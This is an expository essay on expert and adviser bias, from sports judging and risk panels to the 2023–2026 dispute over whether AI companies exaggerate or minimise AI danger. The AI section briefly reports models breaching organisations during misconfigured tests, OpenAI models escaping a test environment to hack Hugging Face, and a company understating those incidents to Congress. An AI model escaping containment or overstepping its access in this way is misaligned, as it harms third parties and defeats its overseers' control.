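Krumer and colleagues studied freeski halfpipe, a sport that changed how it combines judges' scores. Skiers perform tricks in a large channel of snow, and each judge scores a run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five judges' scores. Since then, panels have usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores don't count. No two judges on a panel come from the same country, so when one shares the skier's nationality, the others' scores provide a comparison. The data cover 29,383 scores from 55 judges.

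| | Compatriot judge's average score relative to the others, without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Men's events | 0.43 points higher | 0.10 points lower |
| Women's events | 0.58 points higher | 0.21 points higher |

Krumer and colleagues also compared scores for the same run and allowed for differences between judges. Favouritism was statistically significant before the change and mostly insignificant afterwards. The insignificant results don't prove that favouritism disappeared, and the remaining gap in the women's events suggests some of it may have remained.

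A judge can still help a compatriot under the new rule, because a highest score that is discarded keeps the second-highest in the average, much as the bank's discarded 5.20 kept 5.13 in the benchmark. Krumer and colleagues suggest that concern for their reputation may restrain judges, since discarded scores remain visible, crossed out, in the published results. From 2019/20, an automatic alert also warned the head judge about large gaps between scores. The alert might explain part of the change, although judges' scores for the same run did not become more similar overall.

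The change gives some evidence about motive. If judges had favoured compatriots only because they sincerely preferred the style of skiing taught at home, a new way of combining scores should have made little difference. But some judges may not have been cheating deliberately before, and may instead have had an unconscious preference that they began to restrain once an outlying score attracted attention.

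Trimming doesn't always have this effect. Ski jumping also has five judges and drops the highest and lowest scores, yet Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski's *Nationalistic bias among international experts* found significant favouritism there between 2010/11 and 2016/17, stronger among judges from more corrupt countries. According to Science Norway, the bias reached 0.22 points for one country, when scores for the same jump typically differed by only about 0.3.

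Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, compared ski jumping with figure skating. Judges in both sports favoured their compatriots. They also appeared to vary their bias with the stakes, the scrutiny they faced and how subjective the scoring was, which a fixed preference for compatriots would not easily explain. In ski jumping, the other judges partly compensated for a colleague's bias, but in figure skating they too gave higher scores to skaters with a compatriot on the panel, which may be a sign of vote trading.

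Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, estimates the direct bias in figure skating at 0.45 standard deviations of the judges' rankings of the same performance. Until the reforms after the 2002 Olympics, skaters in effect competed for the best median rank. If five of nine judges ranked a skater first, that skater would win even if the other four ranked them last. This protected the result from a biased minority but let any five judges decide it by agreeing in advance.

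There is some direct evidence that figure skating judges agreed on rankings in advance. In 1998 one judge secretly taped another, Yuri Balkov of Ukraine, saying how he planned to rank the skaters. In 2002 five judges allegedly agreed to put a Russian pair first. The French judge said that her national federation had pressed her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in another event. She later withdrew the statement.

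The International Skating Union responded by hiding which judge had given which score, so that judges could secretly break such deals. It later replaced the median rank with a trimmed mean. Zitzewitz found that the total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel, including any traded votes, rose by about 20 per cent after the union introduced anonymity, although the increase was not statistically significant. The advantage rose slightly again under the new scoring system. Anonymity made it harder for partners in a deal to check on each other, but it also stopped outsiders from identifying biased judges. In freeski, where favouritism fell, the results still showed who had given each discarded score.

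Zitzewitz also found that the central body in ski jumping tended to select judges with the smallest past biases, while national skating federations tended to select those with the largest. A scoring rule can do little about bias if the people who appoint the panel want biased judges.

### One expert who dominates an average

In the 1980s two organizations estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute worked for the utilities. Large earthquakes are rare in that region, so both relied heavily on expert judgment. Livermore's mean estimates were much higher than the Institute's at many sites, and one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts reportedly had a large influence on them.

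This can happen without anyone exaggerating. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 per cent of it. The median would be 1 in 100,000 whether the fifth expert was right or wrong, much as using a median would have reduced the influence of the consultant's estimate for the shuttle's engines.

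In 1997 a committee sponsored by the commission, the Department of Energy and the utilities' institute recommended a different procedure. Experts would evaluate all credible models, including those they disagreed with, instead of only defending their own. A facilitator would lead structured discussions, test the reasons for outlying views and try to represent the range of opinion among informed specialists. The facilitator could use unequal weights if equal ones gave a misleading picture.

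This procedure can expose a mistake that a formula would average in. It can also expose an exaggeration if the expert can't explain where the number came from. But, as with any demand for reasons, whoever judges the reasons gains some of the outlier's influence. The history of the Livermore study supports using the procedure against dominant outliers, but it doesn't show whether the procedure deters experts who have a stake in the result.

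### Worst-case assumptions inside an agency

American agencies that assessed cancer risks applied a kind of worst-case rule before any panel met. Guidelines that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1986 told its assessors to look for a "plausible upper bound" on the risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, describe how assessors chose high values at one step after another:

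- They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, though few did.
- They calculated the greatest individual risk for someone who spent a whole life at the most polluted spot, without going indoors or to work.
- They used the results from the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones.
- They converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13 times.

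Each choice might seem prudent, but their effects multiply and can make the combined estimate extreme. If assessors set five independent factors at twice their expected values, the estimated risk is 32 times the expected one. Suppose instead that the five factors are equally uncertain, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and are each set at a level that the true value has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The true risk would then have only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of exceeding the estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which three factors, each with two possible values, produced estimates that differed 35,000-fold.

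These high estimates could lead an agency to control the wrong risk. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. Something similar could have happened in 1985, when the EPA was considering tighter limits on lead in petrol. Critics objected that less lead might mean more benzene, which causes cancer. The agency extrapolated its benzene estimate from workers exposed to more than a thousand times the normal concentration, but its estimate of deaths from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The agency tightened the limit anyway, partly because even the inflated benzene risk was small.

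Nichols and Zeckhauser would have assessors report how likely each estimate is to be correct and let policy makers act on the weighted average. If a risk has a 90 per cent chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of being 1 in 10,000, the weighted average is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the upper estimate but almost twice the most likely one. A society that especially fears cancer can spend more to prevent it without exaggerating its probability.

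The dispute became public in 1990, when the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the president, criticized "reasonable worst-case" assumptions in its annual report on regulation. Richard Belzer, an economist at that office, defended the criticism the following year. Belzer's *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* uses a proposed workplace limit on cadmium as an example. Regulators relied on an animal study that predicted ten times the risk found in a good study of people. Of the five models they had for estimating the effects of low doses, two put the lifetime risk near the proposed limit at about 1 in 1,000, and two others put it near zero.

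According to Belzer, defenders of the agencies' methods thought it prudent to err on the side of caution with substances that might cause cancer, and said that using one model for every chemical gave stable results and made risks comparable. Agencies relied on animal tests partly because they were unwilling to wait for human deaths before acting. Belzer dismisses the arguments for the model, but he was on one side of the dispute, and waiting for proof did real harm, as with asbestos. The need for caution is a stronger argument for acting early than for high estimates. Using one model doesn't make risks comparable if it overstates some more than others, as it did with A and B.

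The agencies deliberately biased their estimates upward, and the guidelines described this openly. But according to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the EPA's policy makers rarely saw the range of estimates or the most likely one, and few people realized how much the assumptions together raised the estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected some officials to start discounting the estimates, as listeners do in the cheap-talk models, but those officials would have had to guess by how much.

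Motive is harder to judge in disputes over details. Two EPA analysts thought the agency's cancer group had overstated the risk from benzene by a factor of 4. A physician hired by the industry put the factor at 10. All of them used the same basic model and data. The physician's figure suited his client best, but this doesn't show he disbelieved it.

### Two dissenters among twenty-two

In 2006 the EPA reviewed its annual limit on fine particles in the air, which was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Twenty of the 22 members of its scientific panel favoured lowering the limit to 13 or 14. The agency kept it at 15 and cited the two members who disagreed.

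The law left the decision to the agency's administrator, who already knew the panel's views. A lower limit did not require unanimous support, so neither dissenter could veto it. The disagreement may have persuaded the administrator, or he may have preferred 15 anyway and found the disagreement a convenient justification. There is no reason to think the two dissenters misreported their views. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained why 15 was low enough to protect public health. The agency lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

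A decision maker who chooses the rule after seeing the reports can thus make almost any divided panel support the decision they prefer. With the same 22 opinions, a median would have favoured a lower limit, while requiring unanimity favoured no change. Announcing the rule in advance prevents this, but strategic experts then know exactly what they have to do to influence the result.

### Votes that can bring blame

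Experts may also vote cautiously because they fear personal blame. Advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote on whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and each member's vote is public. After more than 140 people died from Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure, newspapers singled out members who had supported it.

Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014) model this fear in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*. If the committee rejects the drug, every member gets 0. If it approves a good drug, every member gains W. If it approves a bad one, every member loses C, and those who voted to approve it lose a further K. Members want the right decision, but they risk the extra penalty only by voting to approve.

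Suppose the evidence as a whole favours a drug, but 5 per cent of such drugs prove harmful. Each member reads the evidence correctly 80 per cent of the time and votes accordingly, and a simple majority decides. W and C are 1, and K is 0.1. The table shows the position of a member who knows the evidence is favourable and is considering a yes vote.

| | Committee of 5 | Committee of 25 |
|---|---|---|
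| Chance that this vote decides | 15% | 0.08% |
| Expected gain from a better decision | 0.14 | 0.0007 |
| Expected blame | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the small committee, the member should vote yes. In the large one, a yes vote hardly affects the decision but carries the same risk of blame, so the member is better off voting no. If enough members reason this way, the committee rejects a drug that they all think it should approve.

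Midjord and colleagues prove that if the best available science can be wrong, a large enough committee almost always rejects the drug, however small the penalty. In smaller committees, adding members can raise or lower the approval rate, because they also bring more evidence. If the members' combined evidence were certain to reveal the truth, a small penalty would do no harm, because as the committee grew, the chance of a mistaken approval would shrink as fast as the chance of casting the deciding vote.

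They then looked at 174 FDA committee votes from 2008 to 2013. The committees had between 3 and 26 voting members, and on average 64 per cent of votes favoured approval. Each additional member was associated with a 1.3 percentage point lower share in favour (p = 0.08). When they allowed for differences between the 21 specialist committees, the estimated fall was 0.9 points and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.29).

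The pattern fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Larger committees might have reviewed more difficult drugs, for example because the agency had invited extra specialists to consider them. Midjord and colleagues found no sign of this, since the share of invited members was not significantly related to the share of yes votes. But nobody recorded how members would have voted in private. Even if fear of blame did change some votes, those affected would have been protecting their reputations, and many of them would have preferred the committee to approve the drug.

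### Risks that assessments leave out

A panel can also understate a danger by not mentioning it. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer suggested that global warming might cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate rapidly, which could raise sea levels by 5 metres. Patt (1997), in *Assessing Extreme Outcomes*, examined how 38 climate change assessments published between 1981 and 1997 dealt with this possibility. He expected panels seeking consensus to avoid the subject, because it might divide them or readers could easily misinterpret it. He expected advisers writing for a particular client to explain it fully, and advocates to mention it selectively.

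| Type of assessment | Detailed discussion | Limited discussion | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Advice for a client | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Advocacy | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The difference between consensus and advisory assessments remained significant after Patt controlled for their length and year. The year matters because scientists became more sceptical of rapid collapse after the early 1980s. All three consensus assessments published by 1984 discussed rapid collapse, but only two of the eleven published from 1987 onwards did. Five of the nine advisory assessments from the later period discussed it.

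The subjects of the assessments explain some of the difference. Five of the nine advisory assessments with a detailed discussion had sea level in their titles, so their authors could hardly have left out the ice sheet. But *Responding to changes in sea level*, a 1987 consensus assessment, didn't mention the possibility, which fits Patt's theory better. Patt also classified the assessments himself, and acknowledges that other theories could account for the results. Some authors may have thought the risk too remote to mention. One glaciologist he quotes put the chance of the ice sheet causing a rapid rise in sea level over the next century or two at about 0.1 per cent.

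In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and co-authors suggested more broadly that climate scientists may be "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed this to professional norms such as restraint and moderation, which can make scientists more wary of dramatic conclusions than of reassuring ones. If so, the scientists understate the danger without intending to influence any decision. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, questions whether scientists are so reticent and warns that the idea gives people a reason to dismiss any scientist who doubts a doomsday scenario.

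The question a panel asks can have the same effect as reticence among its members. *Why climate science needs to learn from risk assessment*, from Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science, reports that Rowan Sutton, the centre's director of climate science, argues that scientists pay too little attention to unlikely events with very large effects. A panel that asks only for the most likely outcome will leave out such events even if its members are candid about them.

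Researchers can measure the direction and size of a distortion when they can compare a report with something else, such as other judges' scores for the same run. Patt could count omissions but had no independent estimate of how much attention the ice sheet deserved. Motive is harder to establish, and the best evidence of it came from the LIBOR traders' messages and the tape of the skating judge. The freeski rule change is less direct evidence, because it shows that judges' behaviour changed but not what they had believed.

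## The AI dispute: accusations of alarmism and of minimization

People who accuse others of misreporting the dangers of AI rarely have written evidence of intent like that left by the traders who tried to move LIBOR, so they usually argue from the interests of those they accuse. One camp believes that AI companies and safety campaigners overstate the danger because they benefit from alarm. The other believes that companies, investors and officials understate it because rules and delays are expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced both accusations in the same month.

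### Extinction warnings and open source

In May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI (Goudarzi, 2023).

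Some critics thought the signatories were wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Others questioned the signatories' motives. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said tech leaders hoped that talk of extinction would trigger strict regulation, according to Business Insider. OODA Loop quotes him saying some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

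On 29 October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduces. He meant that they were trying to get rules that suited their own companies. His criticism of worried scientists was different. He said that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks) and the fellow researcher he was addressing were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, which doesn't imply that they were insincere. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture, NBC Chicago reported.

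LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest, because it was giving its models away and a ban on open models would have hurt it. Ng's charge also only partly fits the list of signatories, because Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company could most easily have absorbed the cost of strict rules, and none of their chief executives signed.

### Anthropic and the White House

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, made a more precise accusation on a podcast in May 2025. He said that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks, quotes both remarks. This is a charge of exaggeration in the sense used here, because Sacks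 accepts that the concerns are real but objects to how much people inflate them.

On 14 October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had published a talk about systems that their makers do not fully understand. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

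A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

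The exemption is a good answer to the charge about startups, but it doesn't cover rivals just above the threshold. If compliance costs 10 million dollars a year, that is 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning 500 million, but about 0.14 per cent for one earning 7 billion, Anthropic's annual rate at the time. A law can therefore spare startups and still favour the largest companies a little.

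Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and called the charge against them convenient for people in the White House who wanted faster development. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried but thought the company benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could work on. Shapira objected that Anthropic's example makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

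The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks compared the federal oversight Amodei favoured to the queues at a vehicle licensing office. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making business difficult across the industry. Amodei answered that he tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He blamed the public's hostility on a lack of trust, and said the fairest criticism was that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the promised benefits.

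### A resignation and a number

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, and added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post, which had over 37 million views.

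Several of the sharpest critics accepted that both men were sincere. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thought they had acted in good faith, but that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, argued that people at these companies know little about how the world works outside their technical field, and that none of them had convincingly explained how a hostile AI would kill every human being. He had earlier said, in a comment quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, that Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but had given a plausible firsthand account of two companies.

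The linguist Emily Bender objected that news coverage treated industry insiders as the experts. Prospect quotes her as saying that "many different kinds of expertise" are needed to counter the power of technology companies. Her criticism applies equally to insiders who promise that AI will cure all disease.

Others suspected an organized campaign. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, cites reports that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. That suggests somebody wanted publicity for his warning, but people also seek publicity for things they believe. According to Marcus, people attacking Coxon spread lies about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

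### What alarm is supposed to gain

Critics allege that AI alarmism benefits its proponents in several ways. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a newer suspicion that companies call for a slowdown because they want to spend less on a race nobody can win.

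| Alleged gain | Who raises it | Evidence against it as a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and investment, because a dangerous machine must be a powerful one | Seymour; Ball, as a possibility | Baker thinks the warnings hurt the industry's business |
| Rules that shut out rivals | Ng, LeCun, Sacks | SB 53 exempts smaller companies |
| Distraction from present harms | Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy | Anthropic also publishes reports on present misuse |
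| Funding and attention for campaigners | Marcus | Some gave up valuable shares |
| Lower spending | A suspicion described in Breakthrough Journal | Anthropic has agreed to huge purchases of computing power |

Each motive would call for a different message. A company that wants sales should present its models as powerful and under control, so Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan was unlikely to help sales. A company that wants to shut out rivals should stress the dangers of rivals' models, especially open ones. A company that wants to distract the public should say little about present harms, but in the same week as Hubinger's post, Anthropic published a report on how people had used Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and fake dating apps (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse As Top Safety Researchers Resign*, 2026).

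Some of these gains can also arise without anyone seeking them. Ball, citing Stilgoe, says that extinction claims may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Marcus says venture capitalists invest billions more each time campaigners warn that AI will kill everyone, and that this has made the leading companies richer. If he is right, the campaigners have been helping the companies they want to restrain. That would be a good reason to change their approach, but they can hardly have adopted it for that purpose.

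### Charges of playing the danger down

Many of the complaints that companies understate the danger come from people who have worked for them. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and little obligation to share what they know about the risks. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to protect staff who speak out. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

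Coxon made a more specific accusation in 2026. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible, although he had heard the same people express fear. If so, their public estimates are lower than their honest ones, the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Only colleagues could confirm this, but Marcus thinks Coxon spent long enough at the two companies, about three years, to describe how people there think.

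Other departures involved a different complaint. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi adds in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about extinction. A company can be careless without being dishonest, because it may sincerely underestimate its risks.

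A letter from Anthropic to Congress is closer to a documented case of minimization. The news agency Anadolu reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for telling Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the criticism and notes that Anthropic later walked the letter back. The gap between April and July suggests late disclosure, but it doesn't show when the company discovered the breaches.

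Blaming a misconfiguration doesn't always minimize the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. In her view, blaming human error holds the company responsible, while talk of a rogue AI lets it escape blame. Calvin, by contrast, treated human error as the excuse. An observer would need to know what caused each incident before deciding which explanation was evasive. Anthropic's retreat from its letter suggests that the letter claimed too much, though the overstatement could have been an honest mistake.

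Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms by listing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering biological questions, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting SB 53. He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in September 2026. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objected that the bill would override state laws without setting a strong enough national standard. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that any override should be narrow and that the company would revise the text.

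On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the Center for AI Safety published "MisAnthropic", a statement whose signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while retreating from earlier commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. They included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, but also co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, who may have commercial interests of their own. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* lists safety campaigners such as Max Tegmark as signatories. About a week later, Wilcox accused Anthropic of amplifying fear to rig the rules in its favour.

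Both accusations could be true of the same company. It might overstate the general danger of AI to get rules that burden its rivals, while understating its own incidents to avoid regulation itself. It might also hold a moderate position that annoys both sides. Criticism from both sides is therefore not evidence that a company is honest or dishonest.

### From interest to insincerity

Most of these accusations rely on the same inference: someone gains by saying a thing, so they probably don't believe it. A small calculation shows how far this is justified. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that an executive believes the danger is serious or does not. An executive who believes it issues a public warning 80 per cent of the time. One who doesn't, and has nothing to gain, does so 10 per cent of the time. After hearing a warning, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at

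0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

Now suppose alarm is so profitable that a disbeliever would also warn 80 per cent of the time. The chance of sincerity given a warning is then still 50 per cent. The warning is no longer evidence of what the executive believes, but it doesn't make the executive look dishonest either. It would do so only if disbelievers were more likely to warn than believers, which could happen if, as Coxon says, frightened executives soften their language while cynical ones feel free to be dramatic.

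The same reasoning applies to reassurance. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. Amodei also wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which would cost Nvidia money. This gave Huang a reason to attack Amodei's warnings whether or not he thought them false, so his financial interest is only a reason to seek better evidence than his word.

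Predictions with dates can supply some of the evidence. One of Sacks's examples of hype was the claim that AI would eliminate half of white-collar jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in May that mass job losses had yet to appear and that Amodei still expected half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear. His 2025 forecast allowed up to five years, so it was too early to call it wrong. If it fails, that will be stronger evidence of poor judgment than of dishonesty.

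### Alexander's defence of the people who warn

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that all the stories of a corporate conspiracy are "clearly false". His reasons are that experts outside the companies worry just as much, the leaders worried before they had companies, and the alleged plots would be very stupid.

For the first, he cites a survey of AI researchers, along with Hinton and Bengio. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but also that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, so Hinton has been independent only since then. Academics may also benefit if the public thinks their field is important. But they gain little from rules that protect Anthropic from competitors, so their concern weakens the regulatory-capture explanation in particular.

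Alexander also lists people who gave something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have given up that much only if they expected to gain even more from fame or campaigning. These sacrifices are therefore much better evidence of belief than a statement made at no risk. But they don't show how common the belief is, because employees who leave without this fear have no reason to say so publicly.

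The second argument relies on records from 2013 and 2017. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a conversation about the risk from superintelligence, the published record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped companies could cooperate. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent such a race. The proposal closely resembles his 2026 call for the industry to "pace the frontier". In the calculation above, the 2013 conversation belongs in the first case, because someone who did not believe in the risk would have had almost nothing to gain by taking part.

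Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun runs a 3-billion-dollar AI company and says he isn't worried. This invites readers to infer that LeCun's financial interest explains his view, a kind of inference Alexander rejects in the rest of the essay. But LeCun dismissed the danger in 2023, before he had that company, although he worked for Meta at the time.

Baker's complaint supports the third argument, since a campaign that makes the public hate a product seems unlikely to sell it. But Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached 65 billion dollars by then, so the warnings had evidently not ruined its business. They may even have hurt the industry as a whole while helping the company that seemed most responsible.

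Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell software. It is less relevant to Sacks's original charge that Anthropic inflates legitimate concerns. Someone could have worried since 2013, believe the risk is 5 per cent and tell Congress it is 20 per cent. That person would be sincere about the danger but still exaggerating. An old conversation can show that the worry is long-standing, but to detect the exaggeration an observer would need a private estimate from the same period as the public one.

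Sincere people can also be wrong. Hinton, Hubinger and Coxon may have reached similar conclusions from the same arguments, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent assessments would be.

A company can exaggerate a risk through its choice of speakers, even if none of them lies. Suppose five employees honestly put a risk at 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and the company arranges interviews only for the last two. The public hears estimates that average 12.5 per cent, while the average of all five is 6.8. A company that puts forward its calmest employees can make the public underestimate the risk. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he raises the issue of who gets to speak when he asks why a company would allow a senior employee to make such a statement. Hubinger was still at Anthropic a week after his post, which shows that the company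 tolerated what he said but not that it arranged it. Journalists also choose which estimates to report, and 10 per cent makes a better headline than 0.1 per cent.

### Many advisers and no fixed rule

No rule turns these public estimates into a decision, so people who warn about AI can attract attention but cannot veto its development. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, according to Alexander. A government that followed the most alarming expert would have halted development long ago. Instead, President Trump wrote on 19 September 2026 that he would not "hinder or stifle" the industry and that existing criminal and civil law could deal with its abuses, as Lind (2026) reports in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. The companies' leaders later agreed to voluntary controls and outside audits.

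The debate looks more like cheap talk between advisers with opposed biases. Officials hear Amodei and Sacks, know roughly which way each leans, and discount accordingly. But the models in which two such advisers reveal most of the truth require that the advisers know the facts and that the decision maker know how strong each bias is. Here the advisers are guessing about an unprecedented event, and they also dispute the size of their biases. If each side assumes that the other is acting in bad faith, officials may discount both honest warnings and honest reassurance.

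Speakers also address several audiences at once. An executive who alarms legislators also alarms customers and investors, which may restrain public exaggeration. Having several audiences also gives companies a reason to stress different things in different places. Anthropic acknowledged in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* notes. According to Mint, the company told investors in its filing for the share sale that each version of Claude can help build the next. It called this process a "virtuous cycle", while its critics regard it as one of the main dangers.

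A false statement to investors can have legal consequences, which gives companies a reason to be truthful in such filings. But companies also list remote risks so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. The filing is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to disclose it, but it reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

### Precautionary triggers inside companies

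A developer's own commitment to act when it can't rule out a danger is the closest thing the AI industry has to a worst-case rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each requires. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Kahn reports that this judgment and the Hugging Face attack led the company to monitor its models' reasoning more closely and tighten its test environments.

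The wording of a company's rule for when to act makes a large difference. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a critical capability. A company that acts only when the capability is more likely than not would carry on. A company that acts unless it can rule the capability out, meaning a probability below, say, 5 per cent, would stop. The choice of that figure may matter as much as the evidence.

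OpenAI makes the judgment itself. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. A worried evaluator can therefore make the leaders consider the question but can't stop the model alone. Under a true worst-case rule, a single expert could veto the model. OpenAI's process removes that veto and gives the final say to the people with the largest financial stake.

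Those leaders could gain from either answer. If they declare the model critical, they accept delays and expensive controls, but they also advertise its power, show legislators that the company can regulate itself, and protect themselves from blame if something goes wrong. If they clear it, they can use and sell it sooner, but they risk a scandal later. In August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, another missed danger would have been especially embarrassing. The announcement could therefore have been sincere, defensive or promotional.

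A company's incentives also depend on what happens after a model reaches a risk threshold. OpenAI formally classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later, with limits on its most powerful cyber functions. An alarm that restricts sales costs a company much less than one that stops them, so it is weaker evidence that the company believes its own warning. Withholding a model altogether costs more, and OpenAI did so with a later model that autumn.

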